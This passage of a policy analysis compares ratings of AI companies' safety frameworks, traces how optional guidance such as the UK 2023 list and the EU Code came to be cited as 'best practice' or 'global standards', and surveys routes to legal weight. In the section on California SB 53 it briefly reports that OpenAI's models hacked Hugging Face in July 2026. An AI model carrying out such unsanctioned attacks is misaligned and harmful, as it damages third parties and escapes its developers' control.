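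An audit is probably the only method that would work for the whole rubric. An outside expert can tell from a published framework whether its commitments are clear, but not whether the product team interferes with the people who carry them out. The paper doesn't test any of these methods. Its sample grades are for five hypothetical frameworks, so it has no results to compare with those of the text-based ratings. Alaga and colleagues also concede that graders might apply such abstract criteria inconsistently, and that a company couldn't tell from a bad grade which commitments to add. A company that loses points on the UK list can see what the government suggested.

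### Criteria from nuclear power, aviation and finance

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a study with a far more specific rubric in December 2025 and revised the study in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and others. That proposal adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

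Under this approach, a company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. If the danger sign passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too, and the company pauses if they can't.

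The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% means nobody could reasonably ask for more. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The scorers ignored model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish many more of them. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and SaferAI published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

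Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), Nvidia and xAI (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

In the study, an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring provision on each criterion from any of the frameworks would score 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Copying every peer's best | Meta | Google DeepMind |
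|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 15% | 12% |

The 54% is useful because it separates practices companies could adopt now from those nobody has yet worked out. In governance, a company could reach 75% by copying its peers, perhaps because banks and airlines long ago defined the roles of chief risk officer and internal auditor. Yet the median company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Companies have less to copy in risk analysis, since none scored even 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

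The same calculation is possible for the White House ratings. At least one of the sixteen companies met each of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, except one on helping citizens understand AI. A company that did everything at least one signatory had done would therefore score 29 out of 30, or 97%. This comparison helps explain why SaferAI's scores are so low. The White House pledges describe things that leading companies were mostly willing to do in 2023, whereas Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

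SaferAI left out six Seoul signatories, including Mistral, that had promised a framework but not published one. Scoring each of them as zero would lower the median further, from 18% to about 14%.

### What SaferAI's criteria miss

Stelling and colleagues admit that they score the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company can score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. The UK guidance had much the same weakness, and borrowing criteria from the nuclear industry doesn't fix it. The credibility criterion in Alaga and colleagues' rubric is meant to address this problem, but graders would need much more evidence to apply it and would probably disagree more.

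A footnote discloses that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which it also graded. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did especially well on governance, where its 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%. This could happen without lenient scoring, because a company that takes advice from the people who later grade it will tend to write down what they look for. Anyone can look for leniency in the published reasons for the scores, but G42's third place is still weak evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind does.

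SaferAI's ratings aren't entirely independent of government texts. In another footnote, SaferAI says that its criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code and suggests that later researchers could map one onto the other to help assess compliance. The resemblance isn't surprising if the Code's drafters also drew on ordinary risk management. SaferAI also used a government text to choose which companies to grade, selecting those that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework.

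### A panel with no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute bases its AI Safety Index on a panel's judgment. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise.

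The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade for information sharing mainly on how a company reports accidents, and another mainly on whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, although they can for the two scorers of the White House pledges.

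Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C-plus. Its score of 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-minus. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D-plus. Z.ai (the Chinese company also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Government texts enter the index in two ways. One is through the information-sharing domain, where three of the ten indicators record whether a company reported under the G7's scheme, signed the EU Code or signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done all three. Signing doesn't seem to have affected grades much. Mistral had signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments and got a D-minus in the domain, while Meta, which had declined to sign the EU Code and filed no G7 report, got a D+.

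The institute also showed the reviewers relevant passages from the EU Code and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, alongside the evidence on each company. It described this mapping as context that set no grading thresholds and was not an "official rubric". How much the reviewers used it is unknown. For example, the index recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their risk thresholds measurable, as the EU Code's signatories promise to do, but a reviewer could have taken that idea from the Code, from SaferAI's work or from their own earlier thinking.

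This arrangement lets the reviewers say that a government's guidance is not enough, which a text-based rater cannot do. Under a purely text-based rubric, a company that did everything its government suggested and nothing else would get full marks. The index instead criticises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it says amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

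Chinese companies face binding rules in areas where American ones mostly make pledges, so the criticism may seem hard on them. The institute recognised this and gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. According to that summary, however, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so a company that waits for the government's instructions on those risks has little to follow.

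### Mistral's objection and the institute's advocacy

Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. The company argued that businesses using its downloadable models can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is better than a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

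This has some merit. One indicator covers preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But Mistral also had no published safety framework or public whistleblowing policy, and it didn't answer the survey. A company that releases its models openly can still publish both documents and answer the survey.

Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. The institute chose the panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, which don't ensure a range of opinion. It also chose the indicators, including whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

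A panel worried about catastrophe will probably lower everyone's grades more than it changes their order. Leaving out the existential safety domain partly tests this, because that worry should affect grades most there and companies did worst in it. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, Google DeepMind's from 2.01 to about 2.2 and Meta's from 1.32 to about 1.5. These are estimates, because the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain. Anthropic would get a B-minus, but the three companies would stay in the same order. The same people graded the other five domains, so this doesn't remove the panel's influence entirely.

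### Three companies under four ratings

The table below compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It has one row for the index's overall result and another for its domain on safety frameworks, because that domain is much closer to what SaferAI graded.

| Rating | Source of the criteria | Material graded | Date of evidence | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | UK 2023 guidance | Answers to the UK government | October 2023 | 82% | 75% | 48% |
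| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | Companies' public documents | To December 2024 | 80% | 77% (all of Google) | 67% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Risk management in other industries | Safety frameworks | 2025 | 34% | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | The institute's indicators and a panel's judgment | Public evidence and a survey | To June 2026 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | SaferAI's indicators and a panel's judgment | Mainly safety frameworks | To June 2026 | B- | C | C- |

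The fall in Anthropic's score from 82% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 does not show that the company became less safe, because the scorers used different criteria and read different documents. Even the two ratings of safety frameworks cover different versions. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the institute's panel had the April 2026 version. Meta had also published a new framework in between. The table also cannot establish that government texts are generally more lenient than other criteria. Testing that would require grading the same documents on the same date with each rubric.

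How high a company scores depends on more than the choice of criteria, however. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the grading to its own panel. Anthropic got 34% from SaferAI and a B-minus from the panel. The panel was grading a newer policy, but one reviewer thought that the policy's weaker promise to pause had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. The changes to the policy seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. More likely, the panel required less for a B-minus than SaferAI did for a high percentage.

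The rankings are more consistent. Anthropic is ahead of Google (or Google DeepMind) and Meta in every row, and Google is ahead of Meta in every row except SaferAI's. OpenAI's position varies a little. It beat Anthropic on the White House pledges but finished just behind Google DeepMind on the UK list.

This agreement is weaker evidence than four separate ratings would normally provide, because the raters share people and materials as well as indicators. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the 2024 grading rubric, commented on the Cambridge group's review. Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote that review, runs AI Lab Watch, a scorecard whose list of safety research the institute used in its index. All four ratings also depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a lot. If raters with similar backgrounds all overrate companies that write detailed policies, that shared bias will make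 their rankings agree.

### Why did Meta pass Google DeepMind?

SaferAI's one reversal in the table is tiny. Averaging the published scores for the four dimensions puts Meta about three-quarters of a percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. With 65 criteria, moving a company from 25% to 50% on one of average weight changes its total by about 0.4 points, so two such increases would have brought Google DeepMind level.

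Still, Stelling and colleagues have a sensible explanation. They graded only what each framework commits the company to do. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta scored 41% on this, the highest of the twelve. Its framework also has more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework uses more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lose marks. Raters who also count safety research and model cards see more of what Google DeepMind does, and tend to put it ahead.

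Microsoft's position changed much more. It tied with Google DeepMind on the UK list, 27 percentage points ahead of Meta, but SaferAI put it three points behind Meta. Some of the change must reflect Meta's progress, since Meta had no safety framework in 2023. SaferAI also gave Microsoft only 7% for identifying risks, compared with 23% for Meta. The UK scorers had given Microsoft a lot of credit for security, which is only one part of what SaferAI looks for in a framework.

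SaferAI's use of aviation and nuclear power instead of a government text may not explain these reversals. AI Lab Watch doesn't take its criteria from a government document either, yet Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Like the institute's index, it covers much more than a company's framework. For these two companies, what each rating assessed seems to have mattered more than where its criteria came from.

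## How does repeated citation turn optional guidance into an expectation?

People who cite a government document usually describe it in a few words, and later writers may know it mainly from those descriptions. Through repeated citation, people can come to treat the document as a set of requirements for companies, although nobody has changed its wording or legal status. The UK's 2023 guidance is a good example because the government made it clear that it was asking for very little.

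### From "emerging processes" to "recommendations"

The UK government used the phrase "emerging processes" in the document's title and "potential list" in its summary, and added that the document was "not the final word". It made the caveats less prominent in its press release, where the statement that the guidance was not compulsory policy appears in the notes to editors, below the supporters' quotations.

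Four days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues left out the disclaimers, called the list "best practice" and graded six companies on it. They put the phrase in quotation marks once, possibly to signal doubt, but their title uses it without them.

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues called the guidance a "list of best practices" in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's study of Anthropic. They also headed a column of their results "DSIT-recommended practice", after the ministry that issued the guidance. Their summary and introduction call the practices "suggested" once but mention none of the government's reservations. They were building on the Cambridge review and may have taken "best practice" from it, but the phrase is so common that they could easily have chosen it themselves. They had certainly read the original guidance, because they quote it at length.

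Later papers cite the guidance as a standard reference. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls it the "most comprehensive and detailed list of safety practices to date" and uses its nine headings as test cases for when regulators should set detailed rules and when they should set broad principles. The description is neutral, but the British government had offered these practices to companies as options, and the paper treats them as requirements that a regulator might impose.

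*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, January 2025) argued that companies' safety frameworks had failed to meet "growing expectations". Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He wrote that researchers' call for precise numerical risk thresholds "broadly aligns" with policymakers' recommendations, and gave the example of the UK government's request for thresholds based on "specific, testable observations". But the UK government accepted thresholds in words as well as numbers. It also warned, in the next paragraph, that such tests were unlikely to detect every risk reliably because the science of evaluating AI was so new, a warning Pistillo doesn't repeat.

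Pistillo's evidence of researchers' views includes a study by Anderson-Samways and colleagues that set out to compare Anthropic with the British government's guidance. The study's demand for clearer thresholds came partly from that guidance, though the numerical limits were the researchers' own idea. A reader of Pistillo's paper sees researchers and a government agreeing, and could easily miss that the researchers had started from the government's text.

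Pistillo also cites Alaga and colleagues for the claim that experts have given existing frameworks low grades, although the only grades in their paper are for hypothetical frameworks. This is a small mistake, but someone who relies on his summary will count one more set of low grades than there was.

Some sources did not strengthen the wording. Alaga and colleagues accurately wrote in September 2024 that the ministry had "proposed seven practices" on capability scaling. The law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on emerging processes* kept the phrase "potential list". The AI Standards Hub, an online database, files the UK government's text under "Reports, resolutions, and position papers".

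A writer's purpose in citing guidance matters more than the number of citations. A law firm that told its clients optional guidance was compulsory would be giving bad advice. A rater, however, has an incentive to present the guidance as an expectation, because reporting that no company follows more than 82% of a list of possible practices would draw little attention.

### How the EU Code became "global standards"

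Something similar happened to the EU Code in December 2025, and much faster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) lists as a key finding that companies "fall short of emerging global standards", and names the EU Code as an example of these standards.

The institute's own press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), added the word "far" and left out the Code. The next day, Reuters ran *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), which quoted the press release's stronger phrase but attributed it to the index. Davies's Euronews article, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, said that companies' efforts often lacked the depth "required by" the standards.

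| Text | Wording | Names the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, key finding | "fall short of emerging global standards" | Yes, as an example |
| Cumming, press release | "far short of emerging global standards" | No |
| Kachwala, story | "far short of emerging global standards" | No |
| Kachwala, headline | "fail to meet global standards" | No |
| Davies, story | "the depth required by emerging global standards" | No |

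The rater therefore began the relabelling itself. Journalists could not tell from the press release that the "global standards" included a voluntary European code. Reuters then dropped "emerging" from its headline, perhaps only to save space. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East went a little further in *AI Companies Falling Short of Global Safety Standards, Study Finds*, writing in the first sentence that the companies were failing to meet "global expectations".

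Eight reviewers graded the companies on 35 indicators and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, though a reader of these headlines would probably think the companies had been tested against a standard. One indicator recorded whether a company had signed the EU Code, but nobody scored the companies on the Code's contents. The institute also advised four of the eight companies (Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) to sign the Code or consider doing so, thus treating the lack of a signature as a shortcoming.

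"Global" has some basis. The research group FAR.AI hosts a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, subtitled "Towards a Global Standard for Frontier AI Risk Management", and companies that sell in Europe have reason to follow the Code wherever they are based. But "towards" and "emerging" both imply that the Code isn't a global standard yet. A journalist could also cover the index well without the phrase. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, focused on the companies' poor grades for existential safety and never mentioned global standards.

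### Why an optional practice starts to feel compulsory

Political scientists and sociologists have studied how people come to feel bound by rules that nobody enforces. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how a norm spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept it. Once about a third of states have done so, the rest tend to follow quickly, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm cascade. Most of the latecomers join because they want other states to regard them as respectable, not because the argument persuaded them. Eventually people may take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

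Safety frameworks have spread in roughly this way. METR promoted the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted it, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at Seoul a few months later. Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers then made similar commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have now published a framework. IBM instead published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A company that wanted to look respectable with little effort might do something like that.

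However, the norm that spread was to publish a framework, which is much narrower than the 42 British practices. For example, the UK government gave audits of training data their own heading, but they are not among the nine elements that METR found to be common in companies' frameworks. A company could still describe its audits elsewhere. Companies also don't take the norm for granted yet, since four of the leading ones have weakened their promises to pause.

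*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Because applicants and employers paid attention to the rankings, even deans who thought they were foolish changed how they spent money and admitted students. Some schools moved students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count. Espeland and Sauder use the term "reactivity" for the way people change what they do because someone is measuring it.

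Organizations that rate AI companies want the companies to respond to their ratings. The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) gives "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as an aim. The institute also lists ways for each company to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". For example, it advised Meta to fill in its survey, and doing so is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

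Meta did not answer it in 2025 but did in 2026, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell from C to D. Other indicators may account for much of both changes. Still, a company can respond to this rating by filling in a form, just as a law school could respond by moving students to a part-time course. The completed form does at least give outsiders some information.

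The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies work out what a vague rule requires. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers came up with written policies, complaints procedures and special offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges as well as employers came to treat these measures as compliance in themselves, often without much evidence that they reduced discrimination.

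Her account fits the UK guidance best. Anthropic's scaling policy came before the British heading on capability scaling, and the Cambridge group used that heading to grade Anthropic's competitors. The EU Code's drafters then asked for a "safety and security framework". The speaker in the FAR.AI talk says this is the Code's name for what companies already call responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks, "or however you want to call it". By July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had compared the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing or had promised.

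The employers Edelman studied were interpreting an existing law, whereas the AI companies wrote their policies before there was any law to interpret. This probably gave the AI companies more influence over what compliance would mean. When Reuters asked OpenAI about its grade, a spokesperson said the company shared its frameworks and research "to help advance industry standards".

Companies that help define good practice can also change it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and now presents some demanding safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic argued that these safeguards only make sense if other companies match them, because a careful company that fell behind would have less influence on safety. It did not lower any of its existing protections, and it added regular risk reports. But a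 rater who judges companies against current industry practice would now be using a weaker standard.

### Fifteen years of the UN Guiding Principles

Non-binding guidance has a longer history in business and human rights. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which create no new legal duties. Under the principles, companies should adopt a human rights policy, check whether their operations harm people (called due diligence) and help to put right any harm they cause. Nathalie Maréchal calls the principles a departure from international human rights law, which had been addressed mainly to governments, because they set out a responsibility for companies, too, to respect human rights.

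Raters soon began scoring companies against the principles. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark published its first results in 2017, covering 98 companies in farming, clothing, and mining and oil. Ranking Digital Rights focused on privacy and free expression at technology and telecommunications companies. Its staff held consultations, commissioned case studies, invited public comments twice and tested the method on 12 companies, according to Maréchal, whereas the Cambridge group had four days.

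The labels grew stronger here too. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) said its scores showed how far companies were meeting "minimum standards". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's later *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon* calls the index itself "a widely recognized global standard". But "minimum standards" describes the UN principles much more fairly than "best practice" describes the UK guidance. The UN principles set out a responsibility for all companies, while the UK government said companies could decide which practices applied to them.

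Companies' scores stayed low even as the principles gained acceptance. Ranking Digital Rights graded 24 companies on 35 indicators in 2019, and few scored above 50%. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark covered 200 companies the same year, and nearly half scored zero on every indicator about due diligence, which is central to the UN principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the first assessment of the largest technology platforms in three years, found companies "stagnating" and in some cases becoming less transparent.

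These figures don't prove that the ratings failed, because the companies might have done even worse without them. Ranking Digital Rights thinks it has had an effect, and it publishes testimonials and stories from investors, campaigners and others it has worked with over ten years. They can describe how they used a ranking in meetings with a company, but they cannot know what the company would have done if nobody had ranked it.

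Better evidence exists for environmental ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel used a rating agency's decision to cover more companies to compare several hundred firms, some newly rated and some not. Firms that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. So a bad grade can change what a company does, at least when investors use the grades and the company can measure its pollution.

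### Have the grades changed what AI companies do?

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies. There are too few of them, and raters have graded nearly all the important ones. The Seoul signatories do allow a crude comparison, though. When Alaga and colleagues wrote in September 2024, thirteen of the original sixteen had yet to publish a framework. By METR's count in December 2025, seven of the thirteen had done so:

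| Seoul signatories without a framework in September 2024 | Number | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by the Cambridge group (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft) | 3 | 3 |
| Not graded by the Cambridge group | 10 | 4 |

This is what we would expect if the grades had worked. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would probably have been among the first to publish anyway, because they are three of the largest companies in the world, with big policy departments and a lot to lose from annoying governments. Inflection, which answered the British request in 2023 but received no grade, has not published a framework. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, which is enough to explain why, so Inflection is not a useful comparison.

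If the UK guidance had shaped the frameworks, they might also have used its language. METR quotes nine companies on thresholds, and none of these passages mentions the guidance or the Seoul commitments. The UK government wrote about "risk thresholds", but six of the nine companies use the term "capability thresholds". Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in its first framework. The companies seem to have read one another's policies more closely than the government's. However, these are only extracts, and a company can take a government's advice without acknowledging it.

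The Seoul summit has a stronger claim to influence than the UK guidance, because the companies promised there to publish frameworks by February 2025. Newer laws could explain some of what came later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". The institute grades these companies and has good reason to credit its own grades for the changes, but it points to the law instead.

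The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claims some influence. He told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously and that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part, compared with almost none at first. But five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, and the share fell from five out of eight to five out of nine because the institute had added Mistral.

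The most specific of these claims is that Google has become more open, and the index may well have contributed to that. The 2025 edition credits Google DeepMind with completing the survey and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. This disclosure is of some use to employees who might need the policy, but it doesn't show that Google treats whistleblowers any better.

The retreat from pause commitments is harder to reconcile with the idea that grades put strong pressure on companies. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment, but the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The reviewers presumably liked other parts of the new policy, and the panel's membership had changed slightly. Even so, a company that looked only at the grade would conclude that dropping the commitment had carried no penalty.

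The documents do show guidance being relabelled. Researchers presented a menu of options as best practice within four days, and a rater and a news agency presented a European code as global standards within about two days. There is no comparable evidence that the grades made any AI company safer. The institute graded Mistral for the first time in July 2026 and placed it last. If Mistral now publishes a safety framework, it will be hard to tell whether the grade was responsible, because the company has also signed the EU Code and is well over a year late in keeping its Seoul promise.

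## Can guidance used for grading gain legal weight?

Guidance can gain legal weight in four ways. Legislators can write a voluntary practice into a statute. A regulator can accept a voluntary code as a way to comply with a binding law. A judge can use guidance to decide what a careful company would have done. Authorities can sue a company that falsely claims to follow a code. The consequences of a poor grade for a company would differ considerably between these routes.

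### Standards in state law

California has already made one voluntary practice compulsory. In Senate Bill 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators noted that the major developers had "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all developers disclosed enough. The law therefore requires a framework from any developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

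The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or require a company to adopt one. A company could probably comply by explaining which standards it considered and why it used only some of them.

Most of the UK's 2023 guidance would probably not qualify. It isn't a formal standard, and the Cambridge group calling it "best practice" doesn't make it an industry consensus. Publishing a safety framework might count as a consensus practice, since METR found twelve companies with one. Inviting outsiders to examine training data would not, because none of the six companies in the Cambridge review met that practice.

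The penalties depend more on what a company writes itself. Only California's attorney general can seek them, up to $1 million per violation, from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, makes a materially misleading statement about it, fails to report a serious incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

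A company therefore faces little risk under this law for writing a vague framework, even if raters grade it low, provided the framework covers the ten subjects. The company faces more risk if it writes a demanding framework and then departs from it, even if raters graded that framework highly.

The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker, has already made an accusation of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

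SB 53 is also narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Its definition of a catastrophic risk helps explain why, since it requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

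A clause in California law could make federal guidance binding on companies that choose to follow it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "guidance document" on incident reporting if its standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A company can then declare that it will comply by following that document. After that, any failure to meet the document's standards violates state law, even if the federal government never meant the document to bind anyone. The clause covers only incident reporting, so it could not give legal force to guidance on red-teaming, for example.

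New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details below come from the bill that produced that version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
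| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What a framework must describe | How the company "approaches" standards and best practices | "In detail", how the company "handles" them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

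New York's law refers to standards in almost the same words, but it doesn't take effect until January. The words "in detail" may matter to raters, because the state could use them to reject a framework that covers every subject in a sentence or two. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on what companies must publish. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

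### How does signing the EU Code help a company?

The Code helps companies meet duties set by two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 sets duties for nearly all providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

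According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with both articles. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on "monitoring their adherence to the code". In practice, this makes the optional Code the checklist for any company that signs it. On a separate page, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

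A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the subjects it covers. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to find another way to show that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, either. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

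The Code serves as a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. Meta declined to sign and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company in this position compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also say that such a company may receive more requests for information.

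The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

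A rater's low score doesn't trigger any of these powers, and it may be poor evidence of a breach. Under the Code, companies give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office but need not publish them in full. A rater who finds no framework on a company's website may be right to give the company no credit, even though the regulator may have a complete copy. But a rater who finds that a signatory released a model without running a test it had promised would give the Commission a useful lead.

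### What would a careful company have done?

Someone harmed by an AI model could sue its developer for negligence. In most common-law countries, including the US and the UK, the claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused the harm. Courts often look at industry customs and published safety guidance to decide what reasonable care involves, but neither is conclusive.

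The classic American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

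The Cambridge group's review contains a possible parallel, because none of the six companies met the British practice on preparing for the worst cases of misuse. Suppose one of their models later caused harm that its developer could have prevented by withdrawing it quickly. The company could point out that its competitors weren't prepared either. The claimant could cite *The T.J. Hooper* in reply and use the UK guidance to show that the precaution was well known and that the company had seen it. The company would then quote the government's warning that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

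British law already gives one set of non-binding guidance a role in court. Much of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, is advisory, and ignoring that advice is not in itself an offence. But the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets either side in a court case rely on the Code as evidence for or against liability. No statute gives the 2023 AI guidance the same status, so a judge would have to decide how much weight to give it.

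The new state laws don't replace negligence claims. New York's RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place. A claimant might still cite a company's framework as evidence of the precautions the company itself thought reasonable. A grade such as "48%" would be less useful because it doesn't identify a particular missing precaution, which the claimant has to prove caused the harm.

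### Soft law in the Shell case

The Dutch litigation against Shell shows how far a court may go in using soft law. Milieudefensie, an environmental group, argued that Shell's contribution to climate change breached the duty of care in the Dutch Civil Code. That duty is partly unwritten, so judges must work out what it requires of a particular company.

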